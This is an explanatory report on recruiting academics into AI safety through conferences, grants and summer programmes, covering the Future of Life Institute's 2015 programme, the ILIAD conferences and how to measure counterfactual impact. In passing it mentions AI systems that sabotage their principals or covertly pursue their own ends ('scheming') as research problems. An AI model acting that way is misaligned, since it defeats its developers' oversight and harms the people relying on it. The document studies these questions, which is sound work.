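# Bringing academic scientists into AI safety: conferences, research grants and undergraduate summer programmes

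## What the three formats are meant to achieve, and how success is measured

AI safety is research on preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems. One part of it, alignment, concerns making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The field developed largely outside universities, and funders and non-profits have since tried to bring in mathematicians, physicists, economists, biologists and philosophers, as well as students who have not yet chosen a discipline. They have mainly used conferences, research grants and summer programmes. This work is called field-building because it is meant to increase the number or quality of people in a research field. Much of it is aimed at non-AI academics, meaning researchers and students trained in disciplines other than AI or machine learning.

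The field is small, though estimates of its size depend on who is counted. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and more than a thousand did by 2025. A little over half of them did technical research. The 2025 figure counts staff at known safety organisations, so it misses academics who do safety work in ordinary departments without advertising it. For a March 2026 column in Mint, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched public profiles and found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Three of the four companies said the estimate was too low but declined to give their own.

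Published work has grown faster than one might expect from these headcounts. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort the abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences and found that the share on safety rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, or roughly 1,300 papers in 2025. The full-time field is still only about a thousand people, so a programme that really added twenty researchers would enlarge it by about 2%.

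### What an outsider might bring

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds alignment research in other disciplines, holds that progress "won't come from one discipline alone". Mechanism design, a branch of economics, illustrates what UK AISI hopes for. Economists use it to write rules that produce the result the rule-maker wants even though the people following them hold private information and pursue their own interests. For example, in a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, bidders who know what the object is worth to them can't do better than to bid that amount.

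A developer has a similar problem with a capable AI model, which may know things the developer does not and may have learned a goal the developer never intended. In UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a list of open problems for economists, the human is the principal, who sets the terms, and the AI system is the agent, which acts under them. The economist Gabriel Carroll showed in 2015 that a linear contract, which pays the agent a fixed share of what it produces, is optimal when the principal does not know what actions the agent has available. His result assumes that no available action, such as sabotage, could do the principal severe harm, which nobody can safely assume of a powerful AI system. Economists can therefore look for a new theorem about the best terms when sabotage is possible and every safeguard makes the system somewhat less useful. Two prominent economists, Dirk Bergemann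 of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, are among the grantees in UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

AI safety researchers have already used one tool of this kind, peer prediction. It is a method for getting honest answers from a crowd when nobody can check them, by scoring each answer on how much it helps to predict other people's answers. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) used it to evaluate language models and reported that it resists deception.

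### Why academics do not simply switch

By one informal account, academics take up a problem when it is doable, important, interesting, publishable and fundable. AI safety does well on importance and interest but worse on the other three, because the field has no benchmark of progress that people trust. Judging a piece of work therefore takes careful thought from a trusted expert, and such experts are scarce. Without one, newcomers, journal reviewers and grant panels cannot tell whether a result is any good.

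Publishing seems to have become easier since then, judging by Silva's count, but mostly at machine learning conferences. A topologist or an economist may get little credit in their own department for a paper there.

Each format addresses a different part of the list. A conference brings outsiders together for a few days with people who know which questions are open, which makes a problem look more doable and may make it more interesting. If the organisers publish proceedings, it also gives researchers somewhere to publish. Unlike a conference, a grant pays for a researcher's next six months and gives them something to show a head of department. Funders often start with a seed grant, a small, short award meant to begin a line of work that larger funding may continue. A grant helps only if the researcher already has a workable question.

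Undergraduate programmes recruit students who don't yet have a speciality to give up. They teach the skills the work requires and, in many cases, provide a supervisor and a stipend. The best-known model in other sciences is Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU), the US National Science Foundation's programme of paid summer research placements. The drawback of recruiting so early is that a student of twenty is years away from independent research and may do something else instead.

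### Redirection and relabelling

Marius Hobbhahn, now head of the AI safety non-profit Apollo Research, ran into most of these barriers as a doctoral student in Tübingen. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) describes between 100 and 200 conversations, depending on what counts as one. They ranged from chats beside a poster to invited talks, and most were with PhD students. People were more open to the subject than he had expected. They responded better to a technical problem, such as how hard it is to understand what happens inside a neural network, than to talk of human extinction.

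Many then asked how they could contribute, but they were often more interested in making their topic sound like AI safety than in changing it substantially. Even people who agreed that the problem was serious and knew they could help rarely changed what they did. Hobbhahn thinks this is reasonable given the risks for PhD students, who need publications in well-regarded venues and whose colleagues often did not regard safety as a serious subject. Bachelor's and master's students were the most receptive. Professors and postdocs were the most dismissive, although he spoke to only a handful of professors and warns against relying on that finding.

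This evidence is Hobbhahn's recollection, with no count of what the people he spoke to later did. They were also largely machine learning researchers, who can move into AI safety with a small change of topic. He could suggest that someone working on reinforcement learning (training a system by reward) try reward design, but a biologist has no similarly close topic to move to. Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist who had raised the subject with 30 to 50 faculty members, replied to Hobbhahn that behavioural and biological scientists were often keen, because many of them study human values. When they asked whether people in AI safety would respect that expertise and collaborate, Miller had to tell them "probably not", because the field put so much weight on technical machine learning knowledge.

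Hobbhahn's observation implies a distinction between redirection, where researchers change the questions they work on, and relabelling, where they describe existing work as AI safety without changing it. An economist who drops Carroll's assumption about sabotage and looks for a new result has redirected, while adding a paragraph about AI to the introduction of a paper on auctions is relabelling. Any count of "new safety researchers" depends on telling the two apart, and they can look the same in a list of grant titles.

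To tell safety research from relabelled work, Hobbhahn asked what problem the research addressed, why that problem mattered for AI safety and how the approach tackled it. He admits that he has relabelled his own work. Relabelled work can still be useful. He found that academics had already written a good deal on robustness and interpretability that safety researchers were reinventing. But because that work already existed, a programme that renamed it cannot be credited with producing it.

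### Whether to recruit academics at all

People inside the field disagree about whether more academics would help. The argument for recruiting them starts from the harm done by isolation, the subject of Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Transformer is an online publication whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, is also the largest funder of AI safety work. Researchers, funders and company staff live and work in a few neighbourhoods of London and the San Francisco Bay Area, where a small group's opinion can pass for established fact. Academics who study language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability rediscover existing methods because they do not engage with academic venues. One group of researchers has compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues its own ends, with the ape-language experiments of half a century ago, in which confirmation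 bias misled investigators. By stepping outside peer review, the field also gives up some of the public trust that scientists enjoy.

*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measured how isolated AI safety is from AI ethics. It scored 6,442 papers by their keywords and found that only 9.5% mixed the vocabulary of the two fields. It did not directly measure AI safety's isolation from economists or physicists.

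The best reply is that academic publishing is slow. Even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, Hobbhahn told Transformer, and that is a very long time at the frontier of AI. Peer review in computer science is also often poor, with overworked reviewers handing the job to ChatGPT. These are fair reasons to post results online first, but much weaker reasons to do without outsiders, particularly in theoretical work, since a proof does not go out of date when a company releases a new model.

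The objection to recruiting academics is that they will bring their incentives with them. One commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*, a forum post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, pointed out that publishing in a serious AI venue requires a demonstration that something works, or a theory of something already observed. It is hard to build a dissertation that way on controlling systems that do not exist yet. Another commenter predicted work "heavy on tractability but light on neglectedness and importance". Silva, who criticises the field on quite different grounds, found that 94% of the safety papers in her sample relied on automated metrics, which is consistent with that prediction. Questions that a computer can score do seem to get published, but we cannot tell from her figure whether they displaced better ones.

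The commenter who made that prediction also gave the usual reply, that academia is so large that the effort could be worth it even if only 0.05% of its safety research proved critical. That percentage is a guess. Applied to the roughly 1,300 safety papers from 2025 in Silva's sample, it comes to less than one paper a year, and someone would still have to find it among the rest.

Two other replies seem stronger. The first is that a funder can choose the questions itself, and UK AISI says in *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* that it deliberately picked areas the safety community underrates. The second is Hobbhahn's own reason, which is that academics review papers, sit on funding panels and teach the next generation, so it matters whether they think the subject is sensible, even if none of them change field. That benefit may well be real, but counting new researchers will not measure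 it.

### Four outcome levels

Organisers can make four claims for a programme, each harder to establish than the one before:

1. People took part.
2. They produced safety research, which excludes relabelled work.
3. They were still doing it a year or more later.
4. They were doing it because of the programme.

The fourth level is a claim about the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the programme. Figures at the third and fourth levels can differ greatly. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours credits it with the equivalent of nearly 100 careers, assuming the courses made each of those people about 10% more likely to join. Unlike the count of people working in the field, the 10% is an illustrative figure, and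 the estimate of careers changes in proportion to it.

A hypothetical example shows how much results can differ between levels. Suppose a summer school has 200 equally promising applicants and the organisers choose 100 by lot. At the end, 80 participants fill in a survey, and 76 of them (95%) would recommend the school to a friend. Within a year, 40 participants have produced work with "AI safety" in the title. The organisers read all of this work and find that 15 of the 40 have relabelled older projects. They also follow up with the 100 applicants who lost the draw.

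| Outcome level | Admitted (100) | Turned away by lot (100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Taking part | 100 | 0 |
| 2. Producing safety research | 25 | 22 |
| 3. Still doing it a year or more later | 20 | 20 |
| 4. Doing so because of the programme | 20 − 20 = 0 | |

Even if every student enjoys a summer school and a fifth of them become safety researchers, the school may have added none, because those students might have entered the field anyway. People who apply to a safety programme are already interested in safety, and those who don't get a place can take an online course or find a supervisor elsewhere. The effect can even be negative if a programme draws people away from more useful work or discourages good ones.

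If only 12 of those turned away had become safety researchers, the school would have added eight. At a total cost of £200,000, that is £25,000 for each additional researcher. Dividing the cost by all 20 would give a misleading figure of £10,000. The organisers still could not be confident that the school had worked, because with 100 people in each group, chance alone could produce a measured gain of eight when the true effect was anything from a loss of about two to a gain of about 18.

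Most organisers have less evidence than this. They email former participants, and those who stayed in the field are more likely to answer. If all 20 stayers reply but only 20 of the 80 leavers do, the organisers will report that half their alumni are still in AI safety, when the real share is a fifth. This is selection bias, the error that arises when the people measured differ systematically from those the claim is about. It also occurs when organisers who did not choose participants by lottery use rejected applicants as the comparison group. Those applicants were rejected because they looked less promising, so they would probably have done worse anyway, and organisers will wrongly credit the programme with the difference. The problem also affects the Center for AI Safety's cost-effectiveness model, which counts benefits in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs), because someone still has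 to estimate what participants would have done without the programme.

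## The Future of Life Institute's 2015 conference and grant programme

The Future of Life Institute, a Boston non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, held a conference in January 2015 and by July had chosen 37 projects to fund. According to the institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, its grants programme was the first peer-reviewed one aimed at keeping AI safe.

Most of the institute's founders came from outside AI. Its president, Max Tegmark, is a physicist at MIT. *The Future of AI*, the institute's booklet of participants' biographies, includes three co-founders: a cosmologist, a researcher in developmental psychology and a doctoral student in statistics. Another founder, Jaan Tallinn, had helped to start Skype.

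### The conference, the letter and the gift

About 80 people met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from 2 to 5 January 2015. Tallinn paid for the meeting, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre that he had also co-founded, helped to organise it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists separate half-day sessions on AI and jobs, the route to human-level AI, the possibility that such a system would rapidly improve itself, and the law on autonomous machines. Each session had a few 20-minute talks and a panel, and participants spent the early afternoons in small groups on the beach. The organisers kept journalists out and did not let anyone repeat a talk without the speaker's permission.

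The founders of DeepMind and several of the best-known professors of AI attended. Participants from other disciplines included economists such as Erik Brynjolfsson of MIT, the law professors Ryan Calo and David Vladeck, and Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement.

A participant from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2015) recorded that an open letter circulated at the conference. The letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, and its signatories came to include research leaders at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft. The meeting also led to a paper on research priorities, which gave newcomers a list of concrete questions in economics, law, philosophy and computer security as well as AI. On 15 January, Elon Musk, who had spoken in the session on self-improving AI, announced a gift of $10 million for research of this kind. The Future of Life Institute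 issued its call for proposals a week later.

### How the institute chose projects

The first round offered about $6 million. The Future of Life Institute's *Grants RFP Overview* (2015) set project grants at normally $100,000 to $500,000 over up to three years, and grants for policy research centres at up to $1.5 million. Projects qualified if they aimed to make AI more robust or beneficial, not just more capable. Applicants did not need earlier publications on the subject, because the institute wanted to draw researchers into areas new to them. It also wanted to fund work that would not happen otherwise, and told applicants that the projects best suited to its grants would generally be poor candidates for National Science Foundation funding.

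Selection had two stages. Applicants first sent a summary of 300 to 500 words, a draft budget and a CV. *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015) reports that about 300 applied, requesting roughly $100 million in total, and that reviewers invited the strongest quarter to submit full proposals of up to 15 pages. Outside experts reviewed these proposals, and a panel of scientists ranked them in late June. About 12% of the original applicants won a grant. The number of applications suggests wide interest but not necessarily commitment, since an academic can write such a short summary in an afternoon without planning to change research direction.

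Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, joined as a second funder during the competition, adding $1,186,000 because it thought that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. That brought the total to about $7 million, although the institute's later programme page gives $6.5 million. Open Philanthropy also placed one of its scientific advisers, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, on the review panel. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four won grants, about a tenth of all the awards. Open Philanthropy believes, but is not certain, that those four would have been rejected in the first round without him.

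Many of the grants were small. Open Philanthropy noted that some three-year projects had budgets averaging about $60,000 a year, less than it would expect one graduate student to cost. A professor who cannot pay for even one student can do little to change what a laboratory works on. The institute had told finalists that requests below $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015) suggests that this advice may have helped drive away some strong proposals from leading institutions, which were withdrawn between the two rounds. The advice may also explain why deep learning, by then the most active part of AI, was under-represented.

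### Who received the money

The institute published the winners' names and project summaries in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, but no breakdown by discipline. The count below sorts the 37 project leaders by their own training rather than by project topic. A few placements are matters of judgement.

| Leader's background | Awards | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| AI and machine learning | 18 | Conitzer, Dietterich, Ermon, Li, Liang, Parkes, Rossi, Rubinstein, Russell, Selman, Steinhardt, Steunebrink, Veloso, Weld, Weller, Wellman, Wooldridge, Ziebart |
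| Other computer science | 5 | Aiken, Christiano, Kumar, Platzer, Vardi |
| Philosophy and ethics | 4 | Asaro, Bostrom, Evans, Wallach |
| Mathematics | 2 | Cotton-Barratt, Fallenstein |
| Psychology and neuroscience | 2 | Herd, Ouyang |
| Economics | 1 | Webb |
| International relations | 1 | Roff |
| Other or mixed | 4 | Baum, Grace, Salamon, Sotala |

Nineteen of the 37 leaders therefore count as non-AI academics or independents in the broad sense, and 14 came from outside computer science. Eight of those 14 (Baum, Bostrom, Cotton-Barratt, Evans, Fallenstein, Grace, Salamon and Sotala) already worked on risks from AI or belonged to the small circle of organisations concerned with them. Only six leaders, about one in six, came from another discipline and from outside that circle.

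The largest award went to people already committed to AI safety. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who had published a book on superintelligent AI the year before, received $1.5 million, about a fifth of the money, for a policy research centre. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names the recipients as his Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, which had helped to run the conference. The four awards for conferences and education came to $448,807, or about 6% of the total, although the Future of Life Institute had expected to spend roughly 15% on education.

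The programme funded one project led by an economist and none led by a lawyer. None of the economists and lawyers who had spoken in Puerto Rico led a funded project. The economist, Michael Webb of Stanford, proposed to study tax policy during a transition to a fully automated economy, a serious subject but hardly research on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Another project, on coordinating large numbers of AI systems that belong to different owners, involved mechanism design, but its leader, David Parkes of Harvard, was a computer scientist.

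### What the grants produced

Open Philanthropy published an evaluation 18 months into the projects. By the institute's count, the projects had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or taken part in 87 workshops. Neither figure separates new safety research from work the grantees would have done anyway, and the workshop count includes events they only attended.

Daniel Dewey, who oversaw Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, thought that four projects were particularly likely to help the field grow. Another nine seemed good enough for Open Philanthropy to consider funding itself, and unlikely to have happened without the programme. He was less impressed by the rest. Eight grants had gone to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement devoted to doing as much good as possible with limited resources, and he thought these recipients were somewhat likely to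 have pursued similar projects anyway. He thought the same of at least some of the six projects on policy and strategy.

Those nine projects, a quarter of the total, are the closest thing to a result at the fourth outcome level, but they are weak evidence. Dewey had not studied the projects in depth and had low confidence in his judgements. He was also not disinterested, since he had helped the institute run the competition before he joined Open Philanthropy, and the institute's staff reviewed the evaluation before it was published.

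Open Philanthropy also tried to assess what its $1,186,000 contribution had achieved. In 2015 it thought it very unlikely that the competition would have funded the extra projects without its money, but it later became less sure. About eight of the 37 projects had been below the funding cutoff when it decided to contribute, but the panel might have funded some of them anyway by reducing other grants. The contribution cost about $148,000 per added project if it added all eight, or nearly $300,000 if it added only four. Six of the eight had gone fairly well, and two had made less progress than expected.

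After this experience, Open Philanthropy was more concerned about relabelling. The call for proposals did little to prevent it, since much ordinary computer science makes systems more robust. For example, André Platzer of Carnegie Mellon University had already built KeYmaera, a tool for proving that aircraft and other machines behave safely, and he proposed extending it to machines that contain AI. That could mean several years of new theory or a modest addition to existing work, and a reader can't tell which from a project summary.

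### Five recipients since 2015

Jacob Steinhardt is the clearest example of someone who stayed in AI safety. In 2015, as a doctoral student in machine learning at Stanford, he received $88,050 to run a summer programme for gifted school pupils. By 2019 he was a professor at Berkeley with a three-year grant of $1,111,000. According to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley*, this grant paid for students to work on robustness and on how AI systems can learn human values. He comfortably reached the third outcome level. But there is little reason to think the 2015 grant made him a safety researcher, because it was for teaching, and he had attended the Puerto Rico conference and was advising Open Philanthropy on AI safety.

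Michael Wellman, an AI researcher at the University of Michigan, received a grant to study how automated traders could destabilise financial markets. Open Philanthropy later funded him again, in the category of measuring and forecasting risks, as part of a $15.7 million programme on alignment. He too reached the third level, but his case is weaker evidence of redirection because simulating competing traders is close to his research on how artificial agents interact.

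Long Ouyang came from outside AI. He had trained in psychology at Stanford, and his project drew on pragmatics, the branch of linguistics concerned with what speakers mean beyond their literal words. Software that writes programs from a user's examples tends to be too literal, so when asked for a word that starts with "a", it may return just "a". Ouyang proposed to make such software infer what the user wanted. By 2022 he was at OpenAI and was first author of its paper on InstructGPT, a language model trained on human feedback to follow instructions. That is third-level success on a closely related problem, and he is the strongest example in favour of the programme's interest in other disciplines. However, AI companies were hiring many people who combined psychology and programming, and he might have reached the same position without the grant.

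Katja Grace also came from outside AI, but she was already a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations. Her project, AI Impacts, collects evidence about how quickly AI will advance and with what effects. Grace (2015) explained in *New funding for AI Impacts* that $49,310 from the Future of Life Institute and $8,700 from another funder would pay for a part-time researcher until September 2016. She continued with AI Impacts afterwards, which puts her at the third level, but she was already there before the grant. The grant may therefore have funded more research without bringing anyone new into the field.

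Heather Roff, a scholar of international relations, received $136,000 to work out what "meaningful human control" of weapons should require, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*. She had spoken in Puerto Rico on the legal framework for autonomous systems before the grants existed, so the award seems to have supported an interest she already had.

None of these five is documented as having gone back to earlier work, although several of the other 32 probably did. Such a return is less likely to leave a public record than a new grant or a job at an AI company, because a professor who finishes a project and goes back to working on compilers has no reason to announce it. Following the recipients who are easiest to find therefore introduces the same selection bias as an alumni survey answered only by people who stayed in the field.

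### Fellowships and a community of academics

The institute later put more of its effort into people at the start of their careers. The archived 2022 Wikipedia article *Future of Life Institute* cites its July 2021 announcement of a new $25 million grants programme. The institute has since offered PhD and postdoctoral fellowships named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. It also set up a community of academics willing to be listed publicly, with their specialities, as interested in AI safety.

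The main weakness of the small 2015 grants was that $60,000 a year was only a minor addition to an established professor's existing programme. A fellowship avoids this by paying for a young researcher's own time over several years. It also fits Hobbhahn's finding in Tübingen that students were the most willing to change direction.

One member of the community, who reviewed applications for the PhD fellowship, has published a favourable appraisal. Before the institute made its list, anyone looking for academics interested in safety had to rely on spreadsheets that were hard to find. The reviewer thought the list made the subject more respectable and helped researchers far from the field's main centres meet each other. Most of the fellowship applications were outstanding, and most came from a handful of universities. The reviewer concluded that the institute could expand the fellowships without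 lowering the standard.

This is a thank-you note from a beneficiary, and it concerns applicants, not what fellows did afterwards. Its one concrete example is a collaborator the reviewer met through the community. The two applied for postdoctoral grants together, but the reviewer then postponed the plan. The concentration in a few universities also has a drawback. Outstanding students at leading universities are the most likely to find other funding, so a fellowship may change less for them than for equally good students elsewhere.

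In July 2024 the Future of Life Institute (2024) announced awards that included studies of AI in health care in Ethiopia and in maternal care in Kenya. These grants went to academics whom the 2015 competition had not reached, but they funded research on the benefits of AI and its effects on society rather than on safety.

### Did the conference make the grants possible?

The institute thinks the conference led to Musk's gift, at least indirectly, because the agreement among those who signed the open letter moved him to pay for the grant programme. Musk gave the same reason at the time. In a statement included in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015), he said that leading AI researchers were calling safety important and that he agreed with them. He announced the gift only ten days after the meeting ended. Open Philanthropy, which had no need to flatter the organisers,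 wrote that the conference had led to "a decisive result".

However, Musk probably already believed that AI was dangerous when he arrived. CSER (2015) describes him as one of its advisers, and the organisers had asked him to speak about runaway machine intelligence. The meeting may instead have persuaded him that respected scientists would work on the problem if someone paid them. An emailed letter could perhaps have done the same, but it seems doubtful that so many heads of laboratories would have signed one without first discussing it with colleagues they trusted.

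The letter also seems to have reached public funders. Open Philanthropy understood that a programme director at the National Science Foundation contacted Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor of AI, partly because of it. Russell argued that one of the foundation's calls for proposals should include language similar to the institute's. The institute's call for grant proposals may also have prompted the contact, but Open Philanthropy was not sure.

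Attendance is a better guide to whether the conference recruited researchers. At least 14 of the 37 grant leaders attended. Three of them, Russell, Francesca Rossi and Bart Selman, had sat on the organising committee, so the meeting did not prompt their interest. Several others, including Bostrom, Grace and Benja Fallenstein, already worked on AI risk. Of the six newcomers from other disciplines, only Roff and Wendell Wallach, an ethicist at Yale, were in Puerto Rico. The other four seem to have come through the open call. The call therefore reached more outsiders than the meeting did, though it might never have existed without the meeting.

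Interest in the subject was also rising for other reasons. Bostrom's book had come out in 2014, the year Google bought DeepMind, and Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had voiced concern about AI. Open Philanthropy made AI risk a priority in March 2015, and one of its staff had been at the conference. Some of the winning teams might have found money within a year or two anyway.

Separating these influences would require a similar conference with no donor present, or a similar grant competition with no conference before it. The institute held follow-up conferences at Asilomar in California in 2017 and in Puerto Rico in 2019, but they are a poor comparison because the field already had funders, jobs and a literature by then. The British government has since also paired a conference with grants. Success there would suggest that the combination can work again, but it would not show whether the conference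 or the grants were responsible.

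## ILIAD: a dedicated conference for mathematicians and physicists

ILIAD is an annual conference for researchers who want to treat alignment as a mathematical problem, whereas the 2015 meeting in Puerto Rico was a single event that brought many disciplines together. *Announcing ILIAD* (Ammann and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2024) invited applications that June, and about 120 people came to Berkeley at the end of August. The organisers called the next two conferences ODYSSEY and AENEID.

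| Conference | Dates | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| ILIAD (2024) | 28 August to 3 September | about 120 |
| ODYSSEY (2025) | 25 to 29 August | more than 100 |
| AENEID (2026) | 3 to 7 August | 150 to 200 expected |

The 2026 figure comes from ILIAD's announcement before the event. The organisers describe all three as five-day conferences, although the 2024 dates span seven days. All three were held at Lighthaven, a venue owned by Lightcone Infrastructure. This non-profit also runs LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish. Tickets are free, and the organisers help with travel and accommodation according to need, though they warned in 2025 that they might not be able to help everyone who asked. Free entry probably matters most to people outside the field, since a mathematician's research grant is unlikely to cover a conference on AI.

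ILIAD is an "unconference", where any participant can propose and lead a session. In 2024 the organisers also ran workshops with specialist leaders because, as they acknowledged in the announcement, some people find so much freedom intimidating. A newcomer who studies topology can run a session on it and be the expert in the room from the first day. But people who already know each other, and know which questions are open, will find it easier to fill a timetable.

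### Why mathematicians and physicists are interested

Some of the programme will be familiar to economists and philosophers. Agent foundations uses decision theory, logic and game theory to study how an ideal agent would reason and cooperate. Work on causal incentives uses models of cause and effect to determine what an agent has reason to do. The subjects that most attract mathematicians and physicists are singular learning theory and computational mechanics.

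Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, turns questions about neural networks into questions about geometry. A toy network might multiply its input by one weight, *a*, and then by another, *b*. The weights affect the output only through their product, *ab*. If the right output is always zero, the network is correct whenever *a* or *b* is zero. On a graph of *a* against *b*, these best settings form two crossing lines, whereas classical statistics assumes a single best point. The crossing is a singularity, and algebraic geometers have long had tools for studying such shapes.

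Physicists will recognise Watanabe's use of free energy, a quantity from statistical mechanics. With *n* pieces of training data, the free energy of a region of settings is roughly *nL* + λ log *n*, where *L* is the average error there and λ measures complexity. An idealised Bayesian learner favours regions with low free energy. In classical statistics λ is half the number of weights, which would make it 1 in the toy network, but the singularity reduces it to ½. The formula implies that the learner can favour a simple, slightly inaccurate solution while data are scarce and then switch to a more accurate one as *n* grows, much as water freezes when it gets cold enough. People who worry that an AI system might suddenly learn something new during training would like to predict such changes, although real networks are not ideal Bayesian learners.

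Computational mechanics, a theory of how complex systems process information pioneered by the physicist James Crutchfield, attracts physicists because it also makes testable predictions about neural networks. In a simple example, someone switches between two biased coins and an observer sees only the results of the flips. To predict the next flip as well as possible, the observer has to estimate which coin is in use and revise that estimate after each flip. For a given random process, the theory describes every estimate an ideal observer could hold and how these estimates are arranged in space. The course materials from Iliad, a non-profit that grew out of the conference, include evidence that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, learn the same arrangement when trained on data of this kind.

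Both theories let newcomers start from what they already know, an advantage the biologists in Hobbhahn's and Miller's discussion lacked. They also make it easy to relabel existing work as safety research. A geometer could prove another theorem about singularities and present it in Berkeley without changing direction. Gietelink Oldenziel says the research groups Timaeus and Simplex build on the frameworks of Watanabe and Crutchfield respectively. Researchers now at those groups led the 2024 workshops on the two theories. They have redirected their work by applying the mathematics to neural networks, but they started before the first ILIAD, so the conference did not cause the change.

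### Papers and people

The organisers wanted a proceedings because, they argue, fields such as game theory and cybernetics benefited from an early conference followed by a journal. The comparison is selective, since few people remember the fields where the same plan failed. In April 2025, more than eight months after the first conference, ILIAD released nine workshop papers. The organisers had asked each author to review two other submissions, assigned at random, and authors often reviewed work outside their expertise. The organisers criticised the delay and the reviewing but were satisfied with the quality of the papers. Their main worry had been too few submissions, but they received enough.

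For the second issue, they planned to complete reviews within two months and pay about $200 for a useful review or $400 for an exceptional one. The reviewer would also write a second abstract, printed beside the author's, explaining what they would have liked to know before reading the paper. This second abstract seems a good way to bring in academics, because it would give heads of department and grant panels an expert's assessment without having to find an expert themselves.

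Authors can also publish the same paper elsewhere, so a physicist does not have to give up a journal article. However, some papers in the proceedings may have existed before their authors applied to the conference. If all nine papers from 2024 are safety research, they are output at the second outcome level, but we cannot tell from the number of papers alone whether the conference prompted them.

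One researcher recalls in *Research Reflections* that writing a paper for ILIAD unexpectedly brought several ideas together. That is a real benefit, but the researcher already had a regular circle of colleagues working on related questions. The organisers do not appear to have published an attendee survey, a count of collaborations, a list of people who moved into alignment after attending, or a breakdown of newcomers and people already in the field.

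Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* reproduces the 2025 conference homepage, which lists 14 confirmed attendees. Six of them were also among the 11 speakers announced for 2024, and most of the 14 were already known for work on AI risk. Simon DeDeo, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, looks more like an outsider. Organisers tend to advertise their best-known guests, though, so the other attendees could have been quite different.

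Even attendees who were new to alignment research had probably taken an interest in it beforehand. The organisers announce the conference on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which few mathematicians read, and encourage people to apply if they are interested in mathematical approaches to alignment. Iliad has since advertised for an outreach specialist to build relationships with researchers in mathematics, physics and computer science, so its staff evidently think their outreach could improve.

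Collecting better evidence would not be difficult. *We ran an AI safety conference in Tokyo* (Blaine, 2024) describes an event meant partly for Japanese researchers new to the field. The organisers surveyed attendees about whether it had achieved its goals. ILIAD could go further, because in 2024 it had many more applicants than places. If its organisers chose among borderline applicants by lot and contacted all of them a year later, they could estimate how much difference attending made, as researchers have done for conferences in other sciences.

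### What a place costs

Open Philanthropy funded the 2025 conference from its budget for building capacity to deal with global catastrophic risks. Good Ventures, the foundation through which it makes many of its grants, lists $200,000 in funding to Epistea, a non-profit in Prague, for the event. A later version of the grant description, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference*, lists two grants totalling $326,630 and says the funder updated the amount in September 2025, the month after the conference.

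With more than 100 attendees, $326,630 comes to at most about $3,300 each, or about $2,700 if attendance matched the previous year's 120. The full cost may have been higher, because there may have been other donors and some attendees presumably paid for their own travel. Attendees also gave up a week's work, worth roughly $2,000 for someone earning $100,000 a year.

The grant was not extravagant for the field. In the same year, Open Philanthropy gave $140,000 for a three-day conference with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, according to Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*. That is about $47,000 a day, compared with $65,000 for ILIAD, though attendance at the Harvard conference may have been quite different.

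If the aim is to bring in new researchers, the cost per newcomer matters more than the cost per attendee, and nobody can calculate it without knowing how many attendees were new. If 20 out of 100 were new, Open Philanthropy would have paid about $16,000 for each of them. If five of those 20 took up alignment research because of the conference, the cost would be about $65,000 per additional researcher. These proportions are invented, but they show that a conference with a low cost per attendee can still have a high cost per recruit. The calculation also leaves out the value of helping existing researchers work together, which may well be ILIAD's main benefit.

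### From a conference to a course

Few people will change their research after one week in Berkeley, and the organisers now also offer longer programmes. Gietelink Oldenziel is executive director of Iliad, which started in May 2025 and had roughly 15 to 20 full-time staff by the summer of 2026. One of its early programmes was a six-week residency for researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields, run with PIBBSS, an organisation that brings scientists from other disciplines into AI safety. *Research Residency, PIBBSS × Iliad* offered stipends of $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. PIBBSS's demanding target for the residency was for participants to win philanthropic funding and continue their research.

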